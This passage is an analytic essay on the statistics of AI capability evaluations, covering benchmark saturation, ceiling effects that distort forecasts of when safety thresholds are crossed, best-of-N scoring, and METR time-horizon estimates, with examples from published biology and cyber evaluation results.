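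For a model with an ability of 5, the 20 hardest questions supply almost four-fifths of the information in the mixed suite, and the easiest 60 supply about 3%. A designer who wants to extend the range has to write harder questions, since more easy ones would add almost no information about such a model.

*Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found few such questions in existing benchmarks. The study fitted a more elaborate statistical model to the answers of 12 language models to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. This model also estimates how sharply each question separates strong from weak models, how often guessing succeeds, and the highest success rate any model could achieve. The difficulty of the hardest questions rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. In the Rasch model, a gap of two logits means a success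 rate of 88%. The language models tested are now old, and the gap for current ones on the same benchmarks must be wider.

Careful selection can greatly reduce the number of questions a test needs if the pool is broad enough. Truong and colleagues report results for AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 questions. A computer that chose each next question for how much information it would add needed about 31 questions to reach 95% reliability, while 50 questions picked at random were not enough. The computer did worse when it could choose from only 1% of the benchmark, which suggests that careful selection cannot make up for a lack of hard questions.

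The Rasch model assumes a single ability and answers that don't influence one another, which may not be true of AI models. Truong and colleagues warn that its comparisons across different sets of questions hold only when such assumptions do. They also warn that AI models differ so much in design and training data that a question may be easier for one family of models than for another of equal overall ability. They cite an analysis of 591 language models in which one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation across benchmarks. Assuming a single ability is therefore a tolerable approximation, but it leaves out about a third of the variation.

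The result about pass marks is more robust than the exact numbers. If every question separates strong from weak models more sharply than the Rasch model assumes, the information at every score rises by the same factor, so a mark at 90% still needs 2.8 times as many questions as one at 50%. Faulty questions increase the penalty for a high mark. Under the formula in *Lost in Benchmarks*, if even a perfect solver had only a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, a score of 80% would carry less than a third of the information it carries on a suite without faulty questions.

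### Best of thirty attempts

Safety testers often let a model try each task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt works, so that they don't underestimate the model. This rule is realistic for some kinds of misuse. An attacker looking for a flaw in a website can often test at home and loses little by failing, so Anthropic thinks even moderate success rates on web hacking could matter. Anthropic is more doubtful about network attacks, where a model that succeeds only after many tries may not help a novice who needs it to work unaided.

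Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also brings a suite's score close to its maximum while the model still fails most attempts. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts and a 99.9% chance in thirty. If every task in a suite is equally hard and the score is the share solved within thirty attempts, a model scores 10% when it succeeds on about one attempt in 285, and 90% when it succeeds on about one in 14. Most of the scale therefore covers models that fail on nearly every attempt. A model that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds both score 100%.

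Counting a task as solved if any of thirty attempts succeeds discards most of the information in those attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has a 20% chance of success, the full record has about a hundred times as much information about the model's ability on that task as knowing only that at least one succeeded. Real attempts are less independent, since a model may misread a task the same way every time, and the score then rises more slowly with the number of attempts.

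Anthropic reported Opus 4.6's score on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, as 93% on a single attempt and 100% within thirty attempts. The 100% adds very little information to the 93%. A model would average 93% over the 37 tasks if it always solved 34 of them and solved each of the other three about one time in seven. That model would still have a 96% chance of solving each of the three at least once in thirty attempts. So a score of 100% within thirty attempts can't distinguish it from a model that never fails, but the single-attempt average can.

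That average is also close to the ceiling. If each puzzle counted as one answer in the Rasch model, a score of 93% on 37 puzzles would have a standard error of 0.64 logits. Repeated attempts reduce the error from luck on each puzzle, but there are still only 37 puzzles, and few are hard for this model.

Anthropic's cyber results by category, all scored on thirty attempts, are even harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 solved 13 of 13 web challenges, 6 of 6 in reverse engineering and 5 of 5 on networks, so its scores in those three categories could not go higher. It solved 16 of 18 in cryptography and 5 of 7 in attacks on insecure programs running on a remote server. With so few tasks, a full score is weak evidence, because a model with a 55% chance of solving each network challenge would solve all five about one time in twenty.

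### Sixty benchmarks

Crowding at the top is common among public benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, most of which developers had used in at least five of their own reports. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed. If the top models are indistinguishable but there is still room above them, they call it stagnation. The definition of saturation doesn't include human-level performance, since models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another. Loss of rule-out value is a separate matter because it depends on a pass mark, and the study doesn't address it.

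To measure saturation, the researchers divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores on each benchmark by the statistical error in that gap. If the result is *R*, the index is exp(−*R*²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points, and the index was 0.22.

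Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation, and 14 of these had at least 0.9. The index doesn't measure whether scores are near the maximum. LiveBench had an index of 0.99 although the leading models scored only about 79%. The study treats this case as stagnation, so the 29 benchmarks can't separate the leading models, but some may have plenty of room for higher scores.

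The number 29 also depends on a convention. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the statistical error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions, which for MATH-500 means about 22 instead of 500. With all 500, MATH-500 would have an index of about 0.14 and move from the highest class to the second lowest. When they used the full question counts for all 60 benchmarks, the order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same class. Their ranking is therefore much more reliable than the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

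A benchmark's age and its number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. That trend isn't statistically significant on its own, but age remained one of the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. They suspect that developers gradually tune their models to any fixed benchmark, though their data can't show the cause.

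Larger benchmarks were less saturated. This is partly because the index depends on statistical error, which shrinks as questions are added, so the same gap between models gives a lower index. The result still agrees with the Rasch calculation, and it matters for safety testing, where suites of 10 to 50 tasks are common.

Several supposed protections made no reliable difference:

- Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to settle the matter for developers who keep their suites secret.
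- Open-ended questions did no better than questions with a fixed set of answers, in a comparison of 31 benchmarks with 28.
- Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- Benchmarks that researchers cite more often were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for age.

Questions written by experts did seem to reduce saturation. Benchmarks that used them were less saturated than others of similar age, although the researchers are cautious about this finding because age and authorship overlap so much in the sample. Their examples of benchmarks that had resisted saturation include ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say that progress on the first version of ARC-AGI stagnated until new kinds of model arrived.

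## How does a pass mark near the ceiling distort the forecast of when it will be crossed?

Forecasters predict when a pass mark will be crossed by fitting a trend to past scores and extending it. When the pass mark is near the ceiling, the predicted date tends to be too early, sometimes by many months. The previous section's example, a suite of 100 equally difficult questions with the ability of the best models growing by one logit every six months, shows how large the error can get.

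### A straight line through two scores

The first model has an even chance on every question, so its expected score is 50%. Its successor six months later is one logit better and has an expected score of 73%. A straight line through the two scores rises by 3.9 points a month and reaches 90% at 10.4 months. If the models keep improving by one logit every six months, they reach 90% at 13.2 months, because a 90% chance means odds of nine to one, which is 2.2 logits.

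The straight-line forecast is only slightly off for lower pass marks. It predicts that the models will reach 80% at 7.8 months, when the true figure is 8.3. For higher marks it is soon badly wrong, predicting a perfect score at 13.0 months, a few days before the models reach 90%.

A forecaster who knows that scores follow an S-shaped curve can avoid this distortion. She converts both scores and the pass mark to logits, draws a straight line through the scores, and finds where it reaches the mark. In this example the scores become 0 and 1 and the mark becomes 2.2, so she gets the correct answer of 13.2 months. The method works as long as a perfect solver would score 100%.

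### Five wrong answer keys

Many suites have faulty tasks, which lower the effective ceiling. Suppose 5 of the 100 answer keys are wrong, and a model never matches a wrong key by chance. Every expected score is then 95% of what it would have been, so the first two models score 47.5% and 69.5%.

The forecaster doesn't know about the faulty keys, so she converts the scores to logits in the usual way, gets −0.10 and 0.82, and concludes that ability grows by 0.92 logits every six months.

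| Pass mark | Her date (months) | True date (months) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.2 | 6.2 | None |
| 80% | 9.7 | 10.0 | 0.4 months early |
| 90% | 15.0 | 17.3 | 2.4 months early |
| 94% | 18.6 | 27.3 | 8.7 months early |
| 95% | 19.8 | Never | No limit |

(The errors come from unrounded dates.)

The forecaster underestimates the pace of progress by about 8%, which pushes her dates later. She also underestimates the ability a model needs to reach a given score, which pulls them earlier, and near the ceiling this second error is much larger. She thinks a model needs 2.75 logits to score 94%, but five of the 100 questions are dead, so it must answer 94 of the other 95 correctly, which takes 4.5 logits.

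The 70% date is right because the second model scored almost exactly 70%, so she hardly extrapolates. The 95% forecast fails because her method gives a date less than two years away for a score that only a perfect solver would average on this suite.

### Why the early scores don't expose the mistake

A straight line always fits two points, so the first two scores can't reveal a wrong assumption about the ceiling. A third score is only weak evidence against one. At twelve months the forecaster expects 85.1%, while the model's expected score is 83.7%. On 100 questions, luck typically moves a score in this range by nearly 4 points, so she can't distinguish the 1.4-point gap from chance. At eighteen months she expects 93.5%, while the model's expected score is 90.5%. That gap is about as large as the typical effect of luck, but by then the models have already passed the 90% mark, more than two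 months later than she forecast.

She would need a suite of about 2,700 questions to detect the problem at twelve months with a gap of two standard errors, and more to account for random error in the two earlier scores.

Converting to logits can't help, because the conversion already assumes a ceiling. The usual formula, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), assumes it is 100%. If the effective ceiling is *c*, the right formula is ln(*p*/(*c* − *p*)), but the early scores can't determine *c*, because a logistic curve with any ceiling from 95% to 100% can fit 47.5% and 69.5% exactly. The forecast date for a 94% mark is then 18.6 months with a ceiling of 100%, 20.3 months with 98%, 23.6 months with 96% and 27.3 months with 95%. Even if progress is perfectly steady, not knowing whether a suite has no faulty keys or five leaves the date uncertain by nearly nine months.

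Forecasters can just as easily overcorrect by assuming too low a ceiling. If a suite has no faults but a forecaster assumes a ceiling of 95%, the forecast puts the 94% mark at 24.2 months, when the models reach it at 16.5. This is the worse mistake for safety planning, since safeguards timed to the forecast would arrive after the model.

Experts can find the ceiling by checking every answer, but checking gets harder as models improve. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio reported a few consistent cases in which models disagreed with the answer keys virologists wrote for VCT, its troubleshooting test. Either the models or the keys could be right. SecureBio said these cases had prompted it to think about how to measure progress on subjects where experts are no longer a reliable standard.

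### Flattening that looks like a slowdown

A forecaster who waits for more data has the opposite problem. The table continues the example of the suite with five wrong answer keys for two and a half years, with ability rising by exactly one logit in every row.

| Month | True ability (logits) | Score | Gain in points | Score in logits, if the ceiling were 100% | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
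| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | | −0.10 | |
| 6 | 1 | 69.5% | 22.0 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 2 | 83.7% | 14.2 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| 18 | 3 | 90.5% | 6.8 | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| 24 | 4 | 93.3% | 2.8 | 2.63 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 5 | 94.4% | 1.1 | 2.82 | 0.19 |

The gains in raw score halve and then halve again, which could be mistaken for a slowdown in the technology. Converting the scores to logits is meant to correct for the way raw scores flatten near the top, but the logits flatten too, because they can't rise above 2.94, the value of a 95% score. By month 30 the logit gain per half-year has dropped to a fifth of what it was at the start, so even someone who makes this correction has what looks like statistical evidence of a slowdown that never happened.

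The false slowdown causes further errors if someone uses it to forecast progress on other suites. Suppose a harder suite has its pass mark three logits above the month-18 model. At the true pace, models will reach it in 18 months. At the apparent pace of the last half-year, 0.62 logits per six months, they will take 29. The same five wrong keys therefore lead a forecaster to expect models to pass the current suite too early and, a year later, to expect them to pass the harder suite too late.

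Progress does sometimes slow, and when models already score near a suite's maximum, a real slowdown looks much the same as flattening caused by the ceiling. Telling them apart requires a second suite on which the same models score nearer the middle of the range.

### Crossings that come undone

The scores so far have not included random variation. Including it turns the crossing date into a period of some months in which a model could either pass or fail. With a 90% mark on 100 questions, the chance that a model passes rises from about 10% to about 90% over roughly five months of progress. With a 50% mark, the same rise takes about three months.

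In the suite without faulty keys, chance variation in the two early scores also adds a typical error of about two months to the forecast date for an 80% mark and a little over three months for a 90% mark. The error is larger for the 90% mark mainly because that mark is further away.

A better model may score below its predecessor. Suppose a developer releases a model exactly at the 90% mark, then a successor that is two months of progress ahead. The successor scores lower about one time in five, compared with about one time in ten around a 50% mark.

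Something similar has happened with Anthropic's long-form virology tasks, which have a rule-in mark of 80%. In these tasks, a model must plan how to acquire a dangerous virus and write the laboratory protocols. The table gives the results for four Claude models in order of release, with VCT for comparison.

| Model | Task 1, influenza (mark 80%) | Task 2, SARS-CoV (mark 80%) | VCT (mark 22.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
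| Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 88% | 39.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.2% | 47.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 90% | 48.3% |
| Opus 5 | 80.2% | 87.2% | 59% |

On task 1, the score fell by about 5 points from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 and by about 5 more to Opus 4.6, which put it below the 80% mark. Opus 5, released in July 2026, cleared the mark by a fifth of a point. Anthropic described that result as meeting the mark and said it had changed the tests only to keep the tools and infrastructure compatible, so a harder version of the task does not explain the drops. If one score above 80% counts as crossing the mark, Claude models had crossed it by Sonnet 4.5. If every later model must also stay above it, they had not crossed it before Opus 5, and the next release could undo that crossing.

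Anthropic's scoring method probably adds to the problem. It reports "max of 5" scores for the first three models, which presumably means the best of five attempts by whichever version of the model scored highest. Taking the best of several attempts favors erratic models. Suppose one model averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and another averages 75% with a standard deviation of 3. The best of five attempts will average about 82% for the erratic model and 78% for the steady one, so only the weaker model passes. Testing more versions of a model also gives it more chances at a high score.

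All eight scores on the two tasks lie between 79% and 91.2%, in no consistent order, while the same models rose by 19 points on VCT. The simplest explanation is that the virology tasks no longer separate these models, and that the 80% mark happens to fall near the bottom of the range in which their scores now vary. Opus 4.6 may really have been worse at this kind of planning than its predecessors, as the protocol-writing trial with PhD-level experts also weakly suggested. The unstable scores mattered little in this case because Opus 4.6 met the marks on nearly all the other tests for the lower biological threshold.

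VCT scores also fluctuate. Opus 4.8, which came between the last two models in the table, scored 47%, slightly below Opus 4.6. With 322 questions, chance typically shifts a score by just under 3 points, so a dip this small is unremarkable. It also doesn't matter, because the pass mark is more than 20 points lower and all recent Claude models have scored well above it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives further examples from the company's AI research tests. On the hardest time-series forecasting task, Sonnet 4.5 just met the human baseline, but Opus 4.6 missed it several months later. On the text-based reinforcement-learning task, which has a pass mark of 0.9, Opus 4 scored 0.675 and its successor, Opus 4.1, scored only 0.475. A trend line drawn then would have pointed away from the mark, but Sonnet 4.5 went on to score 0.850 and Opus 4.6 passed the mark with 0.975.

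The choice between best and typical results can also shift a crossing by more than one model. For the simulated four-legged robot, Anthropic had scaled the scores on the easier version of the task so that the mark was 1. Opus 4.1's best run reached 1.005 and Sonnet 4.5's reached 1.302, while Sonnet 4.5's median run was still well below the mark. By best run, the crossing came with Opus 4.1. By median run, it had not yet come with Sonnet 4.5. (This task has no ceiling, so a suite with unlimited room can have an unstable crossing date as well.)

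### Where the tests sit, and how late the alarm comes

A forecast that puts the crossing too late matters less if testers notice the crossing promptly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out how the placement of tests affects the delay between a crossing and its detection.

In their mathematical model, danger lies on a single scale from 0 to 10, and each test looks for a particular level of it. Tests for levels above an AI system's true level always fail. Tests at or below the true level may detect it, and a function *r*(*y*), the test sensitivity rate, describes how well the tests cover level *y*. The testers' estimate of the danger is the highest level at which any test succeeds. If the system's true level is *y*ₜ and the threshold is *y*\*, the chance that the testers miss the crossing is

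exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ.

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level affect the chance that a crossing goes undetected. Tests below the threshold may succeed without showing that the system has crossed it, and tests above the true level fail. If the sensitivity rate just above the threshold is 2, a system one unit past the threshold goes undetected 14% of the time. If the rate is 0.1, it goes undetected 90% of the time.

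Bova and colleagues tried several arrangements, with danger rising by one unit per time step. They compared a well-funded set of tests with one that had a quarter of its sensitivity. A crossing counts as missed if no test has detected it by the time systems reach the top of the scale.

| Where the tests are | Well-funded tests | Poorly funded tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, threshold at 5 | Almost never missed; average delay 0.5 steps | Just under 10% missed; delay 1.5 steps |
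| Thin above 6, threshold at 5 | About 10% missed; delay just under 0.5 | 40% missed; delay 1.27 |
| Thin above 6, threshold moved up into the thin region | Over 80% missed; delay about 1 | Over 80% missed; delay about 1 |

In the bottom row, spending on tests below the threshold has almost no benefit. In the poorly funded column, the average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when the tests above 6 become sparse, because the average covers only detected crossings and most of the late detections have dropped out of it. The system now misses four in ten crossings, so an organisation that judged its monitoring by how quickly it had caught past crossings would overrate it.

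Bova and colleagues also tried the reverse arrangement, with little testing up to level 6 and plenty beyond it. The testers then detect the crossing about one step later than with even coverage, but they get almost no warning because their estimates before the threshold are far too low. Testers need questions below the threshold to forecast a crossing and questions above it to detect one. A suite with its pass mark near the ceiling has many questions below the threshold and few above it, so it most resembles the arrangements in which coverage ends just beyond the threshold or before it.

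The comparison is loose. The paper's rates are illustrative, and it concludes that real evaluations are hard to convert into such rates. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that once a test has succeeded, it will succeed for every later system. The testers' estimate can therefore never fall in the model, so the sequence 89%, 84.5%, 79% could not occur. In practice, a developer has to worry about both overestimating and underestimating a system's capability.

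Bova and colleagues anticipate the false slowdown. In one of their policy scenarios, funding for new tests shrinks while measured danger grows more and more slowly, and it becomes hard to tell whether the slowing is real or caused by limited testing. They also warn that forecasters who rely heavily on past estimates may expect a turning point much later than it arrives. Limited testing and too much faith in a trend therefore make forecast dates too late, whereas overlooking the ceiling makes them too early.

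### A forecast that missed by years for other reasons

One real forecast of a crossing date has a clear outcome, which the ceiling did not affect. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, and most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030.

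The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on VCT. The institute then tested the models with SecureBio and found that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of top-performing virologists. The typical forecast had put this more than five years later.

SecureBio measured o3 at 43.8% on the whole of VCT, so a mark that o3 could match must have been far below 100%. In that range a suite measures best and a straight-line forecast introduces little error. The largest finite error in the invented examples, about eleven months, is also too small to explain a miss of this size.

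The participants more likely misjudged the starting point. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the o3 result. Anyone who placed the top-team mark after 2030 must have believed that models were well behind, or that the best team was far ahead of an ordinary expert. By October 2024 a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, about 1.5 times the experts' average. A forecaster who knew that score would have chosen an earlier date under almost any guess about the pace of progress.

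The forecasters may also have overestimated the human experts, as SecureBio did even though it wrote the test. Each official answer is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio found that individual experts were worse than it had expected at reaching that answer, while leading models were surprisingly good at it. It attributes this to the models having absorbed the views of a whole field, while a single virologist mainly knows their own part of it. If so, much of the forecast error came from misjudging the experts, and no model of AI progress would have corrected it.

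The crossing date here also depends on how "expert" is defined. Models passed the median virologist in February 2024 and the top team by April 2025, so the choice of pass mark could shift the crossing by up to fourteen months. Both marks are in the lower half of the scale.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted the results of a randomised trial in which people attempted three core laboratory tasks, some with language models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with models would succeed, but 5% did. For the internet-only group, the forecast was 12% and the result was 7%. The generalist forecasters were more accurate than the virologists and biosecurity experts. Making every predicted date a few years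 earlier would have improved the VCT forecast but made this one worse.

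## What does crossing a full suite say about the next increment?

A perfect score on a suite sets a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. If a turkey pushes a kitchen scale to its five-kilogram maximum, the cook knows only that the turkey weighs at least that much. Similarly, a perfect score on the suite of 100 equally difficult questions gave only a lower limit, 3.5 logits at 95% confidence.

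A perfect score on a suite barely helps a developer estimate how far the model is from the next capability threshold. Suppose that threshold is at 8 logits, and before the test the developer thinks the model is equally likely to be at 5 or 8. A model at 5 answers all 100 questions correctly 51% of the time, and a model at 8 does so 97% of the time. A perfect score therefore raises the probability that the model is at 8 from 50% to about 65%. At a hypothetical pace of one logit every six months, the two possibilities are 18 months apart.

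Censored scores also distort a trend line if the forecaster treats them as exact. One convention counts a perfect score as half a mistake to keep its logit finite, which gives every perfect scorer on this suite 5.3 logits. If three successive models all score 100, the line through them is flat, however fast they are improving. A forecaster can instead treat each full score as a lower bound, as medical statisticians do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends. That removes the false plateau but leaves the recent pace of progress almost unmeasured.

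### METR's time-horizon suite

METR, the research organisation that tests AI models, built a scale on which the ceiling is less obvious. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained with a result that a program can check. METR pays skilled contractors to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve amounts to

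p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, and says nothing about how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people.

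In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of those estimates, along with later estimates for two Anthropic models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March. The last column converts the width of each interval into months of progress, assuming horizons double every four months.

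| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 9 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 11 |

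The interval for Opus 4.6 ranges from no improvement over its predecessor to completing half of the tasks that take a person more than a week and a half of full-time work.

The intervals widen because the suite runs out of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and five take 16 hours or more. METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. Lee puts the longest task at about 30 hours, so the last two intervals both extend beyond anything in the suite.

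Near the top of the suite's range, doubling a model's time horizon changes its score only a little. If β is 1, which roughly fits Mythos Preview, and all 31 long tasks are treated as 12-hour tasks, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 18 and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 23. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of nearly four between two equal models, so the suite can hardly detect an improvement that takes the industry about four months. A model with a 64-hour horizon would solve about 26, which is far enough above the 16-hour model's score to notice. METR similarly said that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model, but that measurements in this range were too unstable for precise comparisons or extrapolation.

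Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

Running each task more times doesn't solve this, because much of the uncertainty is about which tasks a model can do at all. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, describes a similar pattern for Opus 4.6. Of 19 software tasks that took people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

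The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, which is odd for a stronger model on the same tasks. This probably doesn't mean that METR measured Mythos Preview better. METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks and runs it has, which can't show how a model would do on 60-hour tasks that the suite doesn't contain.

### How the estimates moved without new models

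In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when there is little data. METR said in a note that month that the effect was up to 20% for recent models. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 is now 12 hours, compared with Becker's figure of 14.5 hours, a drop of about that size. This choice in the curve-fitting added more than two hours to the estimated horizon, though it would hardly have mattered if there had been plenty of long tasks.

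The estimates for Opus 4.5 show how the upper limit depends on the suite. On the original 170 tasks, its estimated time horizon was 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 21 hours. On the larger suite, the estimate was 5.3 hours and the upper limit fell to 12. By October 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file gave 4.9 hours and an upper limit of 10.4. The upper limit had halved while the central estimate hardly changed. Ruling out a capability depends on the upper limit, so a reader of the first version would have had to allow for a time horizon twice as long as the later data supported.

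METR has since released a longer suite, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a press report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

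This lets us check METR's censored estimate for Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra came out about six months after METR tested Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours, steady doubling every four months would predict about 45 hours for a leading model by then, close to a 40-hour week. If it was 55 hours, the leading models would have got worse over the summer. The true figure was therefore probably near METR's lower bound.

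The check is imprecise because changing the tasks also changes the scale. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The check also came eight months after the original test, enough time for horizons to double twice at the pace METR reports. That was too late for anyone who had to decide in March what safeguards Mythos Preview needed.

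### What a lower bound can settle

A decision sometimes requires only a lower bound on capability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a separate suite that tests what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored near the top of the suite's range, so the estimate of its 50% horizon is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had earlier predicted, as their median, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The bottom of the new interval is above 7 minutes, so the 2028 level arrived early, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the 30-minute level has arrived too.

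In a safety framework, a full suite can confirm that a model has passed a threshold within the suite's range, but the next threshold is usually outside that range.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the alarm about METR's suite is overdone, because the suite is nearly full only at a 50% success threshold and has plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right that the higher thresholds leave room. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, where the suite has many more tasks on either side, so that figure is better measured than the 50% horizon.

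The relief is temporary, though, because going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace. METR says that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort it badly. Marcus's more lasting point is that 95% reliability matters more than 50% to a developer that needs to know whether a model can do a job unattended.

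### Is one doubling as large as the next?

Time horizons, unlike percentages, have a meaning in human terms at every point on the scale. A forecaster who assumes that the next threshold needs a horizon of, for example, one month can count the doublings required and multiply by the time per doubling. This works only if the doublings are about equally hard to achieve, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that they are not.

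Fithian used item response theory to re-analyse METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models. To fit its curve, METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead estimated the shape from the data and found that difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and roughly linear elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

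GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, about 40 minutes by Lee's figures. Nearly all of that increase fell within the flat stretch, so some of the fast doubling of 2024 may reflect how METR's tasks are distributed. The distribution can't account for all of the fast growth, because the horizon also rose about sixfold between o3 in April 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every four months, entirely above the flat stretch.

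The shape of the curve above 16 hours is unknown because the 228-task suite has only five tasks that long. Another flat stretch would make the next few doublings come quickly with little gain in ability, while a steep stretch would make progress appear to stall.

Errors in the human times matter too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in METR's human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that equals almost five months of progress. A forecast of when models will reach a month-long horizon would be off by the same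 amount, even if the pace of progress were known exactly.

### Room on the scale without a mark that means anything

Anthropic's creative biology questions present a different problem. Opus 4.6 scored far above the biology PhDs, but two-fifths of the scale remains above its score, apart from any faulty questions, so the suite can still rank better models.

Anthropic could not say which score on the test would matter. The expert average is the only point on the scale tied to anything outside the test, and models passed it long ago. Nobody has evidence that a model scoring 75% could help a weapons programme in a way that a model scoring 60% could not. A developer could set a threshold at 80% because it is a round number, as with some of the thresholds for other suites, but would learn nothing from a model crossing it beyond the score itself.

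*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a general version of this argument. A higher benchmark score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. The essay argues that scores probably preserve the order of models' real abilities and little else, so a small increase in score may reflect a huge increase in what a model can do, or a trivial one. If so, a comparison with experts works as a pass mark because it only requires knowing whether the model is better than they are, but the scores can't be used to determine how far above them is too far.

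Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect", after the proverbial frog that stays in the pot because the water warms slowly. Without a meaningful threshold, people naturally compare each new model with the one before it. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about 8 points, or 0.3 logits, and no one would order new safeguards because of a step that small. But ten such steps add up to 3 logits, enough to take a model from a 50% chance of answering a question correctly to a 95% chance, and no comparison with the previous release would have raised an alarm.

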